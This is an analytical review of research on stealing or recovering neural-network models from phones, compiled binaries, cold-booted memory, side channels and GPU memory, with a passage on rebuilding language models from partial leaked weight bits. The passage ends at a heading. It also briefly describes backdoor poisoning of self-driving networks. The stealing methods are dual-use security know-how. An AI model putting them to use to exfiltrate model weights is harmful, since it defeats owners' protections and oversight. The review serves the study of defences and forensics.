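Memory capture is unnecessary when a readable copy of the model is already in the phone's storage. Ren and colleagues classed 61% of the 15,435 models they found as readable, 37% as in custom formats and 2% as encrypted. In the THEMIS sample, more than 98% were readable, but that search relied on typical model file names and may have missed encrypted files with other names.

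Large companies leave models readable too. Google's SafetyCore service, introduced for Android in November 2024, uses a network to check images for nudity and other sensitive content, and Google Messages blurs the images that the network flags. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), who work at the company Skyld AI, found the network stored as an ordinary TensorFlow Lite file among the service's downloaded files. Because every Android phone with the service used the same model, one copy was enough to study the filter on all of them.

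The file showed that the network took a 224×224-pixel color image and returned four numbers, but the researchers had to infer the task from the network's structure and its outputs for test images. Some of the four values rose above 0.5 for explicit images but not for harmless ones.

The weights were also quantized to 8-bit integers. To turn such an integer back into an approximate weight, software needs a scale factor s and a zero point z, the integer that stands for zero:

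w ≈ s × (q − z),

where q is the stored integer. If s is 0.02 and z is 10, a stored 60 represents a weight of 1.0. The SafetyCore file included both constants, and Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the original model and a version with the weights converted back to floats.

Guyomard and colleagues argue that encryption alone would not have protected the model. Encrypting the file, or downloading the model straight into memory for each use, would have hidden it from a search of the phone's storage. But most inference engines (the software that runs the network) are open source, so anyone with full control of the phone can find where the engine receives the readable model.

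The evidence for this argument comes from the studies of encrypted apps, not from SafetyCore, whose model wasn't encrypted and didn't have to be captured from memory. That evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues recovered many models from memory, but the empty buffers that *THEMIS* describes show that unfamiliar decryption code can defeat a tool built for the usual functions. In practice, the protection is the extra work each app requires, which hinders automated theft more than it hinders someone interested in a single model.

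### Models compiled into machine code

The argument about encryption also depends on the app passing a serialized model to an inference engine. A deep learning compiler, such as TVM or GLOW, can remove the need for both. It compiles each of the network's operators (convolution, pooling and so on) into a machine-code function, producing a program that runs the network on its own. Storage and memory may then contain no standard model file, and so no format label to search for and no header listing shapes and layers.

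A decompiler tries to reconstruct the network from the compiled program. It must identify the operator that each function performs, the shapes of its tensors, its settings and its connections to other operators. It must also find the weights and restore their original order, because compilers rearrange them to suit the processor. Compilers often merge several operators into one function, which hides the boundaries between layers.

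*NeuroDeX* presents a decompiler that uses a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, to help identify the operator each function implements from an approximate reconstruction of its code. The decompiler also runs the program and records which memory each function uses. If one function reads what another has written, their operators are connected.

Observed sizes then help determine the missing shapes. For an ordinary convolution with square filters,

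input channels = number of weights / (output channels × filter width²).

The first layer of MobileNetV1 has 864 weights and 32 filters, each three pixels wide, so it must have 864 / (32 × 9) = 3 input channels. Other settings leave no trace in the weights at all. The stride is the number of pixels that a filter moves at each step, and padding is the border added around the image. They affect the size of the output:

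output width = ⌊(input width + 2 × padding − filter width) / stride⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If a three-pixel filter reduces an image from 224 to 112 pixels, a stride of 2 with one pixel of padding fits. A stride of 2 without padding would give 111. *NeuroDeX* describes trying small values first until a combination fits, which is possible only because the decompiler knows the sizes of both the input and the output.

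The researchers tested it on 96 programs compiled from 12 image-processing networks. For the 88 that were not quantized, it identified 99.22% of operators correctly with TVM and 97.62% with GLOW, and it recovered their settings almost perfectly. But one wrong operator can ruin a network. At 99.22% accuracy, if errors were independent, all the operators in a 100-operator network would be identified correctly only about 46% of the time. The researchers therefore corrected the remaining errors, some by inspecting the code by hand. Half of the identification errors were in a group that needed this manual work.

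After these corrections, the recovered networks gave practically the same labels and confidence scores as the compiled programs in tests that usually used 500 inputs. The exception was Inceptionv1 compiled with GLOW, where 96.4% of labels matched. The researchers attribute the mismatches to small numerical changes during compilation, because the recovered network agreed fully with the original network before it was compiled.

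Quantized programs were much harder to recover. Across eight of them, the recovered network's top label matched the original's 72% of the time on average and 26.4% in the worst case. The weaker results came from programs that used one scale factor for the whole network. For programs with separately calibrated scales, the top labels matched at least 73% of the time, but the researchers had to estimate the scales by training on the program's answers to 5,000 images. These models behave similarly to the originals but are not exact copies.

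NeuroDeX also performed better than BTD, an earlier decompiler, in a comparison that corrected for overlap between BTD's training and test data. *NeuroDeX* reports that about 58% of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data. After the researchers removed the test networks from the training data and retrained BTD, it identified operators with an average accuracy between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler and version.

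None of these figures measures recovery from a memory image. NeuroDeX must run the complete program, because it compares what each function reads and writes over time. A memory image may contain the program's code and weights, but later operators may have overwritten the intermediate results of earlier ones.

Developers can make decompilation harder by disguising the calculations. In *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace simple arithmetic with longer formulas that give the same result. For integers, for example, x − y equals (x XOR y) − 2 × ((NOT x) AND y), where the capitalized operations work on individual bits. They extended this technique to fractions by temporarily converting them to very long integers. Their method reduced the share of functions that BTD could reconstruct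 from 100% to 4.51% without changing the networks' outputs. With the best earlier protection, BTD could still reconstruct about 37%.

The protection probably adds substantial overhead, since it represents each 64-bit number with 2,240 bits during a disguised calculation. It also hides the operations rather than the weights. In Hu and colleagues' worked example, the numbers are ordinary floats until the calculation begins, so the weights of a network protected this way could still appear in that form in a memory image.

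## Recovering a model from a damaged memory image: the DeepFreeze experiment

The phone studies copied data from running apps, so the bytes they captured were correct. In their *DeepFreeze* experiment, Won and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi single-board computer that supplied a neural network to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. They chilled the Pi's memory and restarted the computer before taking the memory image. This process changed some of the bits, so they had to repair the model as well as find it.

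### A format that suits carving

Carving means finding data by its content or format, without following addresses. It was enough to recover the model here because the stick's software, OpenVINO, loads a decrypted model from two serialized blocks: a text description of the network, followed by the weights.

For each layer, the description gives the operation and settings such as stride and padding. For each weight tensor, it gives the data type, the shape, and the position and size in the second block. For example, OpenVINO's format guide has a tensor of 64×3×3×3 32-bit floats, which takes up 6,912 bytes. The tensor shapes give the total number of weights to expect in the second block. In the experiment, that block held only 32-bit floats in layer order, so the description also showed where each tensor began and ended.

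The weakness of this approach is that the pages of one block may be scattered across an image of the whole machine. An unclosed tag shows that part of the description is missing, but the weights have no such marks. The six network designs came from *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), where the versions for handwritten digits had 21,840 to 85,670 parameters. Even the smallest would fill 22 pages. The search that Won and colleagues published reads the weights straight through, which works only if those pages are next to each other, and they do not explain how they handled pages that were not.

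### Repairing the description

A flipped bit in a letter usually produces a different character. *Exploring Low Complexity Embedded Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Chatterjee, 2021), a thesis by one of the DeepFreeze researchers, shows simulated errors changing "version" to "wers)on" and "output" to "mutput". The description uses a small, fixed vocabulary and strict rules for opening and closing tags, so a dictionary and a syntax checker can correct most of these errors.

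Numbers are harder to repair, because one flipped bit can turn a 3 into a 2 or a 1, and all three are valid dimensions. The format has some redundancy that could reveal such errors. If a tensor of four-byte values takes up 6,912 bytes, its dimensions must multiply to 1,728, so a single wrong dimension would give the wrong product. Won and colleagues do not mention using this check.

DeepFreeze recovered the architecture in all 100 runs for each of the six networks. However, only about three in a million of the bits set to 1 had decayed, so a 10,000-character description of the architecture would usually contain no errors. At the much higher error rates simulated later, about one character in 23 would be wrong. The paper gives no separate success rate for repairing the description at those rates.

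### Telling weights from text

Won and colleagues then searched for the weights with two tests. One checked whether the bytes were valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, which allows only certain sequences of bytes. They examined the memory eight bytes at a time, the length of two weights, and kept any group that was not valid UTF-8 as possible weights. This also excluded memory filled with zeros, which is valid UTF-8 and would otherwise look like a long run of zero weights.

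Some weights look like text by coincidence. About 1% of random eight-byte groups are valid UTF-8, so a network with 21,840 weights would contain roughly 100 such groups. The published search starts over at each one, so it would almost never reach the expected number of weights. The software Won and colleagues used presumably tolerated some of these groups.

The second test required at least 90% of the values to lie between −5 and +5. Only about half of random 32-bit patterns fall in that range, so encrypted or compressed data would fail. Other arrays of small floats, such as activations, could pass both tests.

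### The effect of one flipped bit

The damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. As a 32-bit float, 0.5 has a fraction of zero and a stored exponent of 126:

0.5 = (1 + 0) × 2^(126 − 127).

Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds 2⁻²⁴, or about 6×10⁻⁸. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7×10³⁸. Won and colleagues treated a weight as damaged if it was outside the range from −5 to +5, or if its absolute value was below 10⁻⁵:

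| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Resulting value | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | No |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | No |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | No |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 0.125 | No |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 2.7×10⁻²⁰ | Yes, too small |
| Highest exponent bit, worth 128 | 1.7×10³⁸ | Yes, too large |

The limits detect four of the 32 possible single-bit errors in this weight, all in the exponent, including the most dangerous one. Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers and found that, on average, about half of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Nearly all of this damage came from flips in exponent bits that made a weight enormous. Random errors do much less damage on average because most hit other bits. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters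 reduced a network's accuracy by no more than 5%.

Detecting a damaged weight does not reveal its original value, so Won and colleagues halved weights that were too large until they fell within the range, and doubled those that were too small. A weight of 0.5 that had been corrupted to 1.7×10³⁸ would become 4, eight times its original value. The correction prevents the network from producing meaningless output but leaves an unusually large weight in place. In later tests they set such weights to zero instead, with comparable results.

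The correction assumes, as a rule of thumb, that the original weights were within the limits. Chatterjee gives a lower limit of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵ for what appears to be the same procedure. The correction would damage a network that legitimately contains values above the upper limit, but mistaking a tiny weight for an error does little harm, since doubling 0.000007 hardly affects the output. Weights of exactly zero would also count as errors, and these are common in networks whose developers have removed unimportant connections.

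The method also assumes 32-bit floats, although Intel staff wrote in a forum thread started by KSehairi that the stick officially supported only 16-bit models and that some 32-bit ones might run. OpenVINO now saves weights as 16-bit floats by default. In float16, one of the same two flips would change 0.5 by about 0.0005, and the other would turn it into 32,768. The limits would still separate these two cases, but the search would have to read the data as 16-bit floats.

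### How many weights were wrong

Won and colleagues report an error rate of 0.04% in the weights and recovery of 99.96% of the memory's contents at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. Chatterjee makes clear that the recovery figures count bits, so at 99%, more than a quarter of 32-bit weights would contain at least one wrong bit. Recovering 62% is close to useless, because about half the bits in completely decayed memory would still be correct by chance.

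The 0.04% is harder to interpret. Won and colleagues apply it to weights, but it is also exactly the share of bits lost at −30 °C. Neither reading fits the decay that Won and Bhasin measured on the same type of board in *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible*. They filled almost the entire memory with ones, about 4.17 billion bits, and 11,373 of them changed to zero. When they filled it with zeros, 375 changed to one. If half of a weight's bits are ones, these rates would damage about 0.0045% of the weights.

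The difference is large even for the smallest network:

| Interpretation | Expected wrong weights out of 21,840 |
|---|---|
| Measured decay rates for bits | about 1 |
| 0.04% of weights | about 9 |
| 0.04% of bits | about 280 |

Differences in conditions may explain part of the gap. Won and Bhasin measured the decay rates under the best conditions. A picture they stored in memory at −30 °C had errors in 0.28% of its bits when read back.

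This uncertainty affects the main result, which is that the recovered networks were almost as accurate as the originals. Won and colleagues trained the six networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the relative accuracy drop:

relative drop = (original accuracy − recovered accuracy) / original accuracy.

The largest relative drop was 0.005, equivalent to falling from 80% to 79.6%, and some recovered networks did slightly better than the originals. The paper introduces this test with the measured decay rates. If those rates applied, most runs involved only a handful of wrong weights. The dangerous flip also needs a zero to become a one, because the highest exponent bit of any weight between −2 and 2 is zero. On the Pi, zero-to-one flips were 30 times rarer than the reverse. The small drop is therefore expected, and it is little evidence of how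 well the range check works.

It is also unclear whether every run used a new memory image. Won and colleagues write that they performed the attack 100 times per network, but Chatterjee labels a similar test at higher error rates "100 corruption iterations", which suggests that software added the errors. Adding errors in software is a reasonable way to study damaged weights, but it would not test whether the search finds the weights in 100 out of 100 real memory images.

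Won and colleagues also tested how closely the recovered copy of one network, LeNet-5, matched the original. They slightly altered images so that one model would misclassify them, and found that the other also misclassified 97.66% of these images. This is good evidence of a close copy, although it does not measure agreement on ordinary images. The copies were much less useful than the original for reconstructing training data. The original network recognized 91% of the examples reconstructed from its own weights, but its accuracy was 47% lower, in relative terms, on examples reconstructed from the recovered networks.

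### Why repeated images barely helped

Won and colleagues took five images at −30 °C and kept the majority value of each bit, but the error rate was still about 0.04%. If each image had independent errors at that rate, the majority vote would have left fewer than one bit in a billion wrong.

The errors kept occurring in the same places. *Lest We Remember* explains why this happens in ordinary computer memory, which stores each bit as an electric charge. Without power, the charge leaks away and the cell settles into a fixed state, zero or one depending on its wiring. Some cells leak faster than others, and Halderman, Schoen and colleagues found that cells fail in largely the same order from one trial to the next. A second image taken under the same conditions therefore mostly repeats the errors of the first.

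### Repair by distillation

Won and colleagues also simulated worse conditions, in which 1% of ones became zeros and 0.1% of zeros became ones. At these rates, about one weight in six would contain an error. The relative accuracy drop reached 0.7, even though the range check had corrected the most extreme values.

DeepFreeze attributes the harm to the many fraction bits, whose errors the check cannot detect. Undetected errors in the sign and exponent bits probably did more harm. A flipped fraction bit changes a weight by at most half its value, while a flipped sign bit reverses the weight's sign and some undetected exponent errors can make the weight 256 times smaller.

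To repair these networks, they used knowledge distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The damaged copy was the student and the original network, still running on its device, was the teacher. They gave the original a set of images, recorded the probability it assigned to each category, and trained the copy to reduce the difference:

loss = Σ p(c) × log(p(c) / q(c)),

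where p(c) is the original's probability for category c and q(c) is the copy's. In a second version, they skipped a random selection of weight updates at each step, to keep the copy from fitting the training images too closely.

The images did not have to come from the original training data. The other images come from STL10, a separate collection of unlabeled photographs. The table gives the relative accuracy drop after repair with the second version.

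| Network | 5,000 original training images | 5,000 other images | 10,000 other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Base, wide | 0.109 | 0.136 | 0.082 |
| Base, dropout | 0.077 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Base, PReLU | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| LeNet5 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| LeNet5, dropout | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.031 |

Won and colleagues summarize the result as a drop of less than 0.1. This is true of all six networks with 10,000 images, but with 5,000 the wide network's drop stayed above 0.1. The number of images mattered more than whether they were the original ones.

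Won and colleagues argue that the damaged weights were valuable because training the same architecture from scratch worked much worse. With 5,000 original images, three of the networks trained from scratch had a relative drop of 0.34 to 0.36, compared with 0.036 to 0.07 after distillation. For the other three, they report values above 27, which is impossible for a relative drop. But the distilled networks benefited from both the damaged weights and the original's answers. Distilling the original into a network with random weights would separate the two effects, but they do not report doing this. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the memory image.

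Distillation also requires the attacker to send input images to the original model and read its full list of probabilities, as Chatterjee assumes in describing the attack. An investigator with only a memory image of a destroyed device could not use this method.

The recovered model is only similar to the original, because training rewards matching outputs, and many different sets of weights can produce them. Won and colleagues tried to get closer to the original weights by training very slowly. For each layer, they divided the size of the difference between the recovered and original weights by the size of the original weights. An exact copy would score 0, and a layer of zeros would score 1. The first and last layers generally came out closer to the original than the middle ones, but some large layers scored above 1, which is further from the original than a layer of zeros. Chatterjee concludes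 that the method can restore a network's accuracy but not its original weights.

Fidelity also declined. After distillation, 82% to 89% of altered images had the same effect on both models, depending on how strongly the images were altered. Other research has found that distillation often produces imperfect copies. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students can make very different predictions from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them exactly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student language model's performance correlated only weakly with its agreement with the teacher.

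### Intel's reply

Won and colleagues informed Intel in March 2021. Intel recommended secure hardware enclaves, which resemble the trusted execution environments on phones. The researchers replied that cheap host computers do not always have them. OpenVINO's security guide suggests Intel's own enclave technology, SGX, for protecting the secrets used in decryption, but the Raspberry Pi cannot use it because it has an ARM processor.

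A simpler defense would be to clear the memory whenever the computer starts. Won and Bhasin found that the Pi's startup software cleared a small cache but not the main memory, so the weights were still there to copy. Clearing the main memory would have stopped this experiment, although Won and colleagues warn that an attacker with more advanced equipment could disable that step.

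## Rebuilding a model from some of its weight bits: the DeepSteal experiment

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) used a memory-fault side channel to read scattered bits of an image classifier's weights from a computer's main memory. These bits were mostly correct but far from complete, whereas the Raspberry Pi image contained nearly all of its model's bits, with a few errors. The researchers used the leaked bits to train a substitute, a new network with the same architecture that was meant to behave like the original.

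### What each bit of a weight reveals

Most of the classifiers had weights quantized to signed 8-bit integers. Such an integer has the value

q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀,

where each b is 0 or 1. If the zero point is 0, the top bit, b₇, gives the weight's sign.

Someone who knows only the top bit knows that the integer lies either between −128 and −1 or between 0 and 127. Each further bit, taken in order from the top, halves the range. For a stored 21, which is 00010101 in binary, the range narrows like this:

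| Leading bits known | Possible values | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
| 00 | 0 to 63 | 31.5 |
| 000 | 0 to 31 | 15.5 |
| 0001 | 16 to 31 | 23.5 |
| All eight | 21 | 21 |

Knowing the lowest bit also rules out half of the 256 values, but it is much less useful. If that bit is 1, the weight could be any odd number from −127 to 127, so its sign and rough size are still unknown. Rakin and colleagues therefore prioritized the top bits, and sorted the weights by how many consecutive bits they had recovered, counting from the top.

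### Packed weights

An attacker can use a leaked bit only if they know which weight it belongs to. PyTorch rearranges weights for speed, so their order in memory differs from their order in the layer's matrix. On x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, PyTorch runs quantized networks with a library called FBGEMM, according to PyTorch's *The FBGEMM Project Homepage*. Google's *The packing stage in gemmlowp*, which documents a similar library, explains that this kind of rearrangement, called packing, puts the numbers in nearly the order in which the calculation will read them.

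On the processor that Rakin and colleagues tested, FBGEMM divides each layer's matrix into chunks of 512×8 weights. It stores the chunks one after another and the weights within each chunk column by column. A full chunk is 4,096 bytes, the size of a common memory page.

A matrix with four rows and three columns shows the effect on a small scale:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
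| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Row-major order would store the numbers from 1 to 12 in sequence. With chunks of 2×2, taken from left to right and then from top to bottom, the packed order is

1, 4, 2, 5 / 3, 6, –, – / 7, 10, 8, 11 / 9, 12, –, –

The dashes mark unused places, which are there because the third column fills only half a chunk. FBGEMM's packed layout can also have such gaps, and they may contain leftover data. The size of a packed block is therefore a less reliable guide to the number of weights than the size of an ordinary tensor.

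Packing is reversible because it follows a fixed rule. In this example, the eleventh place holds the weight from row 3, column 2, whatever its value. Anyone who knows the matrix's shape and the chunk size can work out the original position of every weight.

The rule varies between machines because FBGEMM's chunk size depends on the processor's instruction set, and PyTorch uses a different library on ARM processors. An analyst therefore needs to know the software and the type of processor as well as the network. PyTorch packs the weights once, when it loads the model, and the packed copy stays in memory while the server runs.

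### Training the substitute

Rakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture, including the layers' sizes and connections, and had about 8% of the labeled training data, which for CIFAR-10 meant 4,096 images. Unlike the distillation in DeepFreeze, the attack did not require sending inputs to the original model or seeing its outputs.

Partly known weights started at the middle of their possible range, and weights without usable bits started at random values. Training then reduced

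loss = classification error + λ × distance of the partly known weights from the middle of their ranges,

where λ is a small constant, around 0.0001. The procedure also moved any weight that had left its range back inside it. It recalculated the ranges as training went on, probably because the scale factor changes with the weights.

The middle of the range is a crude guess because trained weights cluster around zero, so an integer known only to be between 0 and 127 is more likely to be 10 than 100. Rakin and colleagues accept that the penalty introduces a bias, but argue that the penalty is weak enough for the classification error to determine where most weights end up. In their comparison, which used the same leaked bits at an intermediate stage of the leak, removing the penalty lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 substitute from 86.3% to 78.8%. The drop was smaller for VGG-11, a larger network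 of an older design, from 81.0% to 78.7%.

### Results on image classifiers

ResNet-18 has 11 million weights. By the end of the longest run, Rakin and colleagues had recovered about 90% of its top bits. This "partial" recovery included all eight bits for 55% to 63% of the weights in every layer. They also trained substitute models using the top bits alone, which made up about 11.5% of the model's bits.

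DeepSteal measured accuracy and fidelity and, as in the DeepFreeze experiment, tested whether images altered to mislead the substitute also misled the original. A low figure in the last column of the table means that the images did mislead the original.

| Network | Leaked bits used | Substitute's accuracy | Fidelity | Original's accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 73.2% | 74.3% | 61.3% |
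| ResNet-18 | Top bits | 89.6% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-18 | All | 89.1% | 90.7% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-34 | None | 72.2% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-34 | Top bits | 90.2% | 91.8% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-34 | All | 88.2% | 89.3% | 1.4% |
| VGG-11 | None | 70.8% | 72.1% | 61.2% |
| VGG-11 | Top bits | 81.6% | 83.3% | 18.6% |
| VGG-11 | All | 84.6% | 86.2% | 16.9% |

The original models had accuracies of 93.2%, 93.1% and 90.0%. An attacker who knew all their weights could reduce these to 0%, 0% and 4.6% by altering the images.

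The altered images are the strongest evidence that the leaked bits helped. Against the two ResNets, the substitutes were almost as useful to an attacker as the original weights. The fidelity figures are less informative because they are only one or two points above the accuracy figures, so most of the agreement could come from images that both networks classified correctly.

For the ResNets, the top bits alone worked slightly better than all the leaked bits. The paper's discussion describes the opposite, but its accuracy figures don't support that. The differences may be due to chance, since they are at most two points and each figure is the worst of three training runs. VGG-11, however, gained three points of accuracy from the additional bits.

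A smaller leak was much less useful. When Rakin and colleagues had only about half of the top bits, their substitute for ResNet-18 reached 76.6% accuracy, just over three points higher than with none. The original model still classified 50.4% of the altered images correctly.

The gain in accuracy might also be smaller when compared with a stronger method that uses no leaked bits. For WideResNet-28, Rakin and colleagues list existing methods that make better use of a small training set. The best of these reached 87.7% without leaked bits, while the researchers' own substitute reached 91.9%, a gain of about four points, compared with 16 for ResNet-18.

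The substitute model's accuracy still depended on training data. With 2% of the training images, about 1,000, the ResNet-18 substitute reached 79.2% accuracy, higher than a substitute trained on 8% of the images without leaked bits. With 1% it reached 71.2%. Rakin and colleagues did not test the method without training images, so the experiment does not show how well a network would work if someone filled in the missing bits without training.

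The benefit also depended on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, leaked bits raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.8% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the original. On German traffic signs, a substitute without leaked bits already reached 98.7%, so the bits could add little accuracy. They still made the altered images better at fooling the original, whose accuracy on them fell from 68.3% to 43.5%.

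The method also worked on 32-bit floats, although the top bit of a float gives the weight's sign but not its size. A ResNet-18 substitute reached 89.8% accuracy, and the original's accuracy on altered images fell to 0.95%. With 8-bit weights, the ResNet-18 substitute's accuracy stayed stable even when 10% of the recovered top bits were wrong.

These experiments are less informative about memory images with missing pages. The leak left gaps throughout the model but still revealed most weights in every layer. A missing page would completely remove up to 4,096 neighboring 8-bit weights, and Rakin and colleagues did not test such gaps.

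### Defenses

One defense was to train the original model on altered images so that it would resist them. A ResNet-18 trained this way correctly classified 76.8% of the substitute's altered images, compared with 80.4% when the substitute had no leaked bits. The defense made the substitute less useful for misleading the original. It did not make the original much harder to copy, since the substitute's accuracy was 82.8%, less than a point below the original's.

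A secure enclave that encrypts its memory would make the leaked bits useless, but Rakin and colleagues warn that large networks may not fit in one. Software could instead decrypt weights only as it needs them. Rakin and colleagues say the cipher takes eight processor cycles per 16 bytes. At that rate, decrypting ResNet-18's weights would take about two milliseconds per image on one 3 GHz processor core, but a language model with 1.5 billion 8-bit weights would need about a quarter of a second for every token it generates.

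### Would partial bits be enough for a language model?

DeepSteal tested only image classifiers. *Kraken* (2026), a study of electromagnetic leakage, calls extracting weights from a distance, especially language model weights, "an uncharted territory". The closest evidence on partial bits comes from compression research.

Nair, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Matryoshka Quantization* that the top four or two bits of an 8-bit integer are a less precise version of it. A language model reduced to its top bits therefore resembles one whose lower bits never leaked. The resemblance is imperfect because a compression researcher has the top bits of every weight and can prepare the model in advance.

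Even under those conditions, the choice of values for the missing bits can greatly affect accuracy. In *MatMoE*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the top two bits of a language model's 4-bit weights. When they replaced the missing bits with zeros, the model scored 0% on one mathematics test and two programming tests. Zeros make the stored integers too small, lowering their average from 7.5 to 6 if all 16 values are equally common. When they instead used the middle of the missing range, as in DeepSteal, the scores rose to 24.5%, 15.2% and 15.8%. They had optimized the model to work with two bits, so an ordinary model would probably do worse.

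*MatGPTQ* (Kleinegger, Crnčević and Alistarh, 2026) shows that the middle of the range gives the smallest root-mean-square error when all the missing values are equally likely. It also explains that the correction does not carry over directly to floating-point weights, because missing bits change a float in proportion to its size, while an integer's missing low bits change it only by a limited amount.

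Retraining makes a much larger difference. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, and then trained the result on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. They measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Starting point for retraining | MMLU accuracy |
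|---|---|
| 2.03 bits per weight | 55.5% |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 54.9% |
| 0.58 bits per weight | 48.4% |
| Random weights | 25.6% |

The original model scored 56.5%. A model with random weights scored about as well as guessing after the same training, so the improvement depended on what remained of the original weights. The top bits in DeepSteal amounted to about 0.9 bits per weight, within the range that Brown and colleagues tested.

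This makes it plausible that a small fraction of a language model's bits could be enough to rebuild a useful model. The evidence is indirect, because the compression method had access to every weight and could choose what to keep, while a side channel leaks whichever bits it happens to reach. Many language models also store their quantized weights in small blocks, each with its own scale factor, which an attacker would have to recover or estimate too. Finally, MMLU measures accuracy rather than fidelity to the original model.

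An attacker may also be able to use public weights if the model is a modified version of a public one. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) considers an attacker who combines a public base model with the target's disguised weights and at most 1% of the training data for its task. In a case like DeepSteal's, the public weights could provide starting values for the missing bits, and these would probably be much better guesses than the middle of a range.

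## Following framework objects from main memory to GPU memory: the AI Psychiatry system

AI Psychiatry (AiP) recovers a neural network's architecture from memory along with its weights, whereas the DeepSteal attack started from an architecture the attacker already knew. Oygenblik and colleagues presented AiP at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024 as a tool for investigators. It takes one image of a computer's main memory and one of its GPU's memory, finds the neural network in them and rehosts it on another machine.

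AiP is meant for networks that keep learning after release, such as the one in a self-driving car. An attacker can show the car misleading examples, and if enough of them enter the training, the network acquires a backdoor. It then behaves normally until a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, makes it give the answer the attacker chose. The manufacturer's copy predates the attack, so it doesn't contain the backdoor.

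An investigator could do black-box testing by sending test images to the network in the car and recording its outputs. White-box testing also examines the weights, but it requires a copy of the network that runs under the investigator's control. Oygenblik and colleagues advise against adding test code to the program in the car, because a crash could destroy the evidence.

### Two incomplete images

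TensorFlow and PyTorch keep the names, shapes and addresses of weights in main memory, so an image of GPU memory contains the weights without this information. If a tensor is on the GPU, the main-memory image contains the address of its values but not the values themselves.

For the 3×3×3×32 first layer of MobileNetV1, for example, AiP has to find the objects in main memory that record where on the GPU its 864 weights start. (Jain and colleagues consider an attacker who has only the GPU's memory.)

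The GPU images in this experiment were easier to use than a raw copy of the memory chips would have been. Each image covered a single process and showed which address ranges that process was using, so AiP could take an address found in main memory and look it up directly in the image. With a raw copy, an analyst would first have to work out which physical location each address referred to.

### Finding the root object

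AiP starts with the image of the whole machine's main memory. An existing forensics toolkit, given a description of the operating system's data structures, identifies the Python process that runs the network. AiP then looks for the root object, the Python object that represents the whole network and leads to its layers.

Python's garbage collector frees objects the program no longer needs, so it has to keep a record of the objects that exist. AiP searches this record. In the TensorFlow experiments, it recovered between 276,576 and 390,855 Python objects from each pair of images.

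The root object often has a revealing type name, such as "ResNet". The name alone is weak evidence, so AiP also checks that the object contains what any network must have, including layers with shapes and types. The layers must form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that data passing through them never returns to an earlier layer.

AiP starts at the root object and traces the model down to its individual layers. For each tensor, it records the name, shape and number of elements, along with a label that gives the dtype and the device holding the numbers. After this stage, AiP has determined that the first layer of MobileNetV1 needs a 3×3×3×32 tensor, but it may not have located the weights.

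### Rejecting the wrong tensors

In TensorFlow, the Python object that describes a tensor may not link directly to the C++ object that holds the address of the tensor's numbers. AiP therefore searches the process's heap a second time for C++ tensor objects that match the descriptions it collected from the Python objects.

The heap can contain thousands of tensors. AiP keeps a candidate only if its name and shape match the descriptions and its addresses lead to valid objects of the expected kind. It also checks the reference count, which is the number of places in the program that still use the object. A count of zero means the program has discarded the tensor.

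For the first layer of MobileNetV1, Oygenblik and colleagues show three candidate tensors, with shapes of 3×3×3×32, 3×3×3×1 and 1×1×32×8, of which only the first fits the layer. They give a harder example in their conference slides, where two tensors have the same shape, the same number of elements (196,608) and a reference count of 1, and both are labelled as being on the GPU. AiP can reject one of them only because its data address is invalid.

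Training can produce duplicates that are harder to exclude. The optimizer, which calculates the changes to the weights, may keep extra tensors with the same shapes as the weights. These are in use, so they would pass the tests for shape, address and reference count. The slides mention optimizers as a source of extra tensors but do not explain how AiP excludes them. AiP probably distinguishes them from the weights by name.

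### Following an address to the GPU

AiP uses a tensor's device label to determine which memory image its address belongs to. If the label is for the GPU, AiP compares the address with the ranges in the GPU image.

Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate this step with three candidate addresses for MobileNetV1's first layer. Two are outside the GPU's address ranges and belong to tensors whose reference count is zero. The third points to a buffer in the GPU image. AiP uses the tensor's shape to determine that it should read 864 numbers from that buffer.

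This works only if the two images agree. Oygenblik and colleagues took the GPU image immediately after the main-memory image, but a program still running between the two captures may free a buffer and reuse it for something else. The old address would then lead to the wrong numbers. If those numbers were also floats, the checks on the address might not reveal the error.

### Rehosting through NumPy arrays

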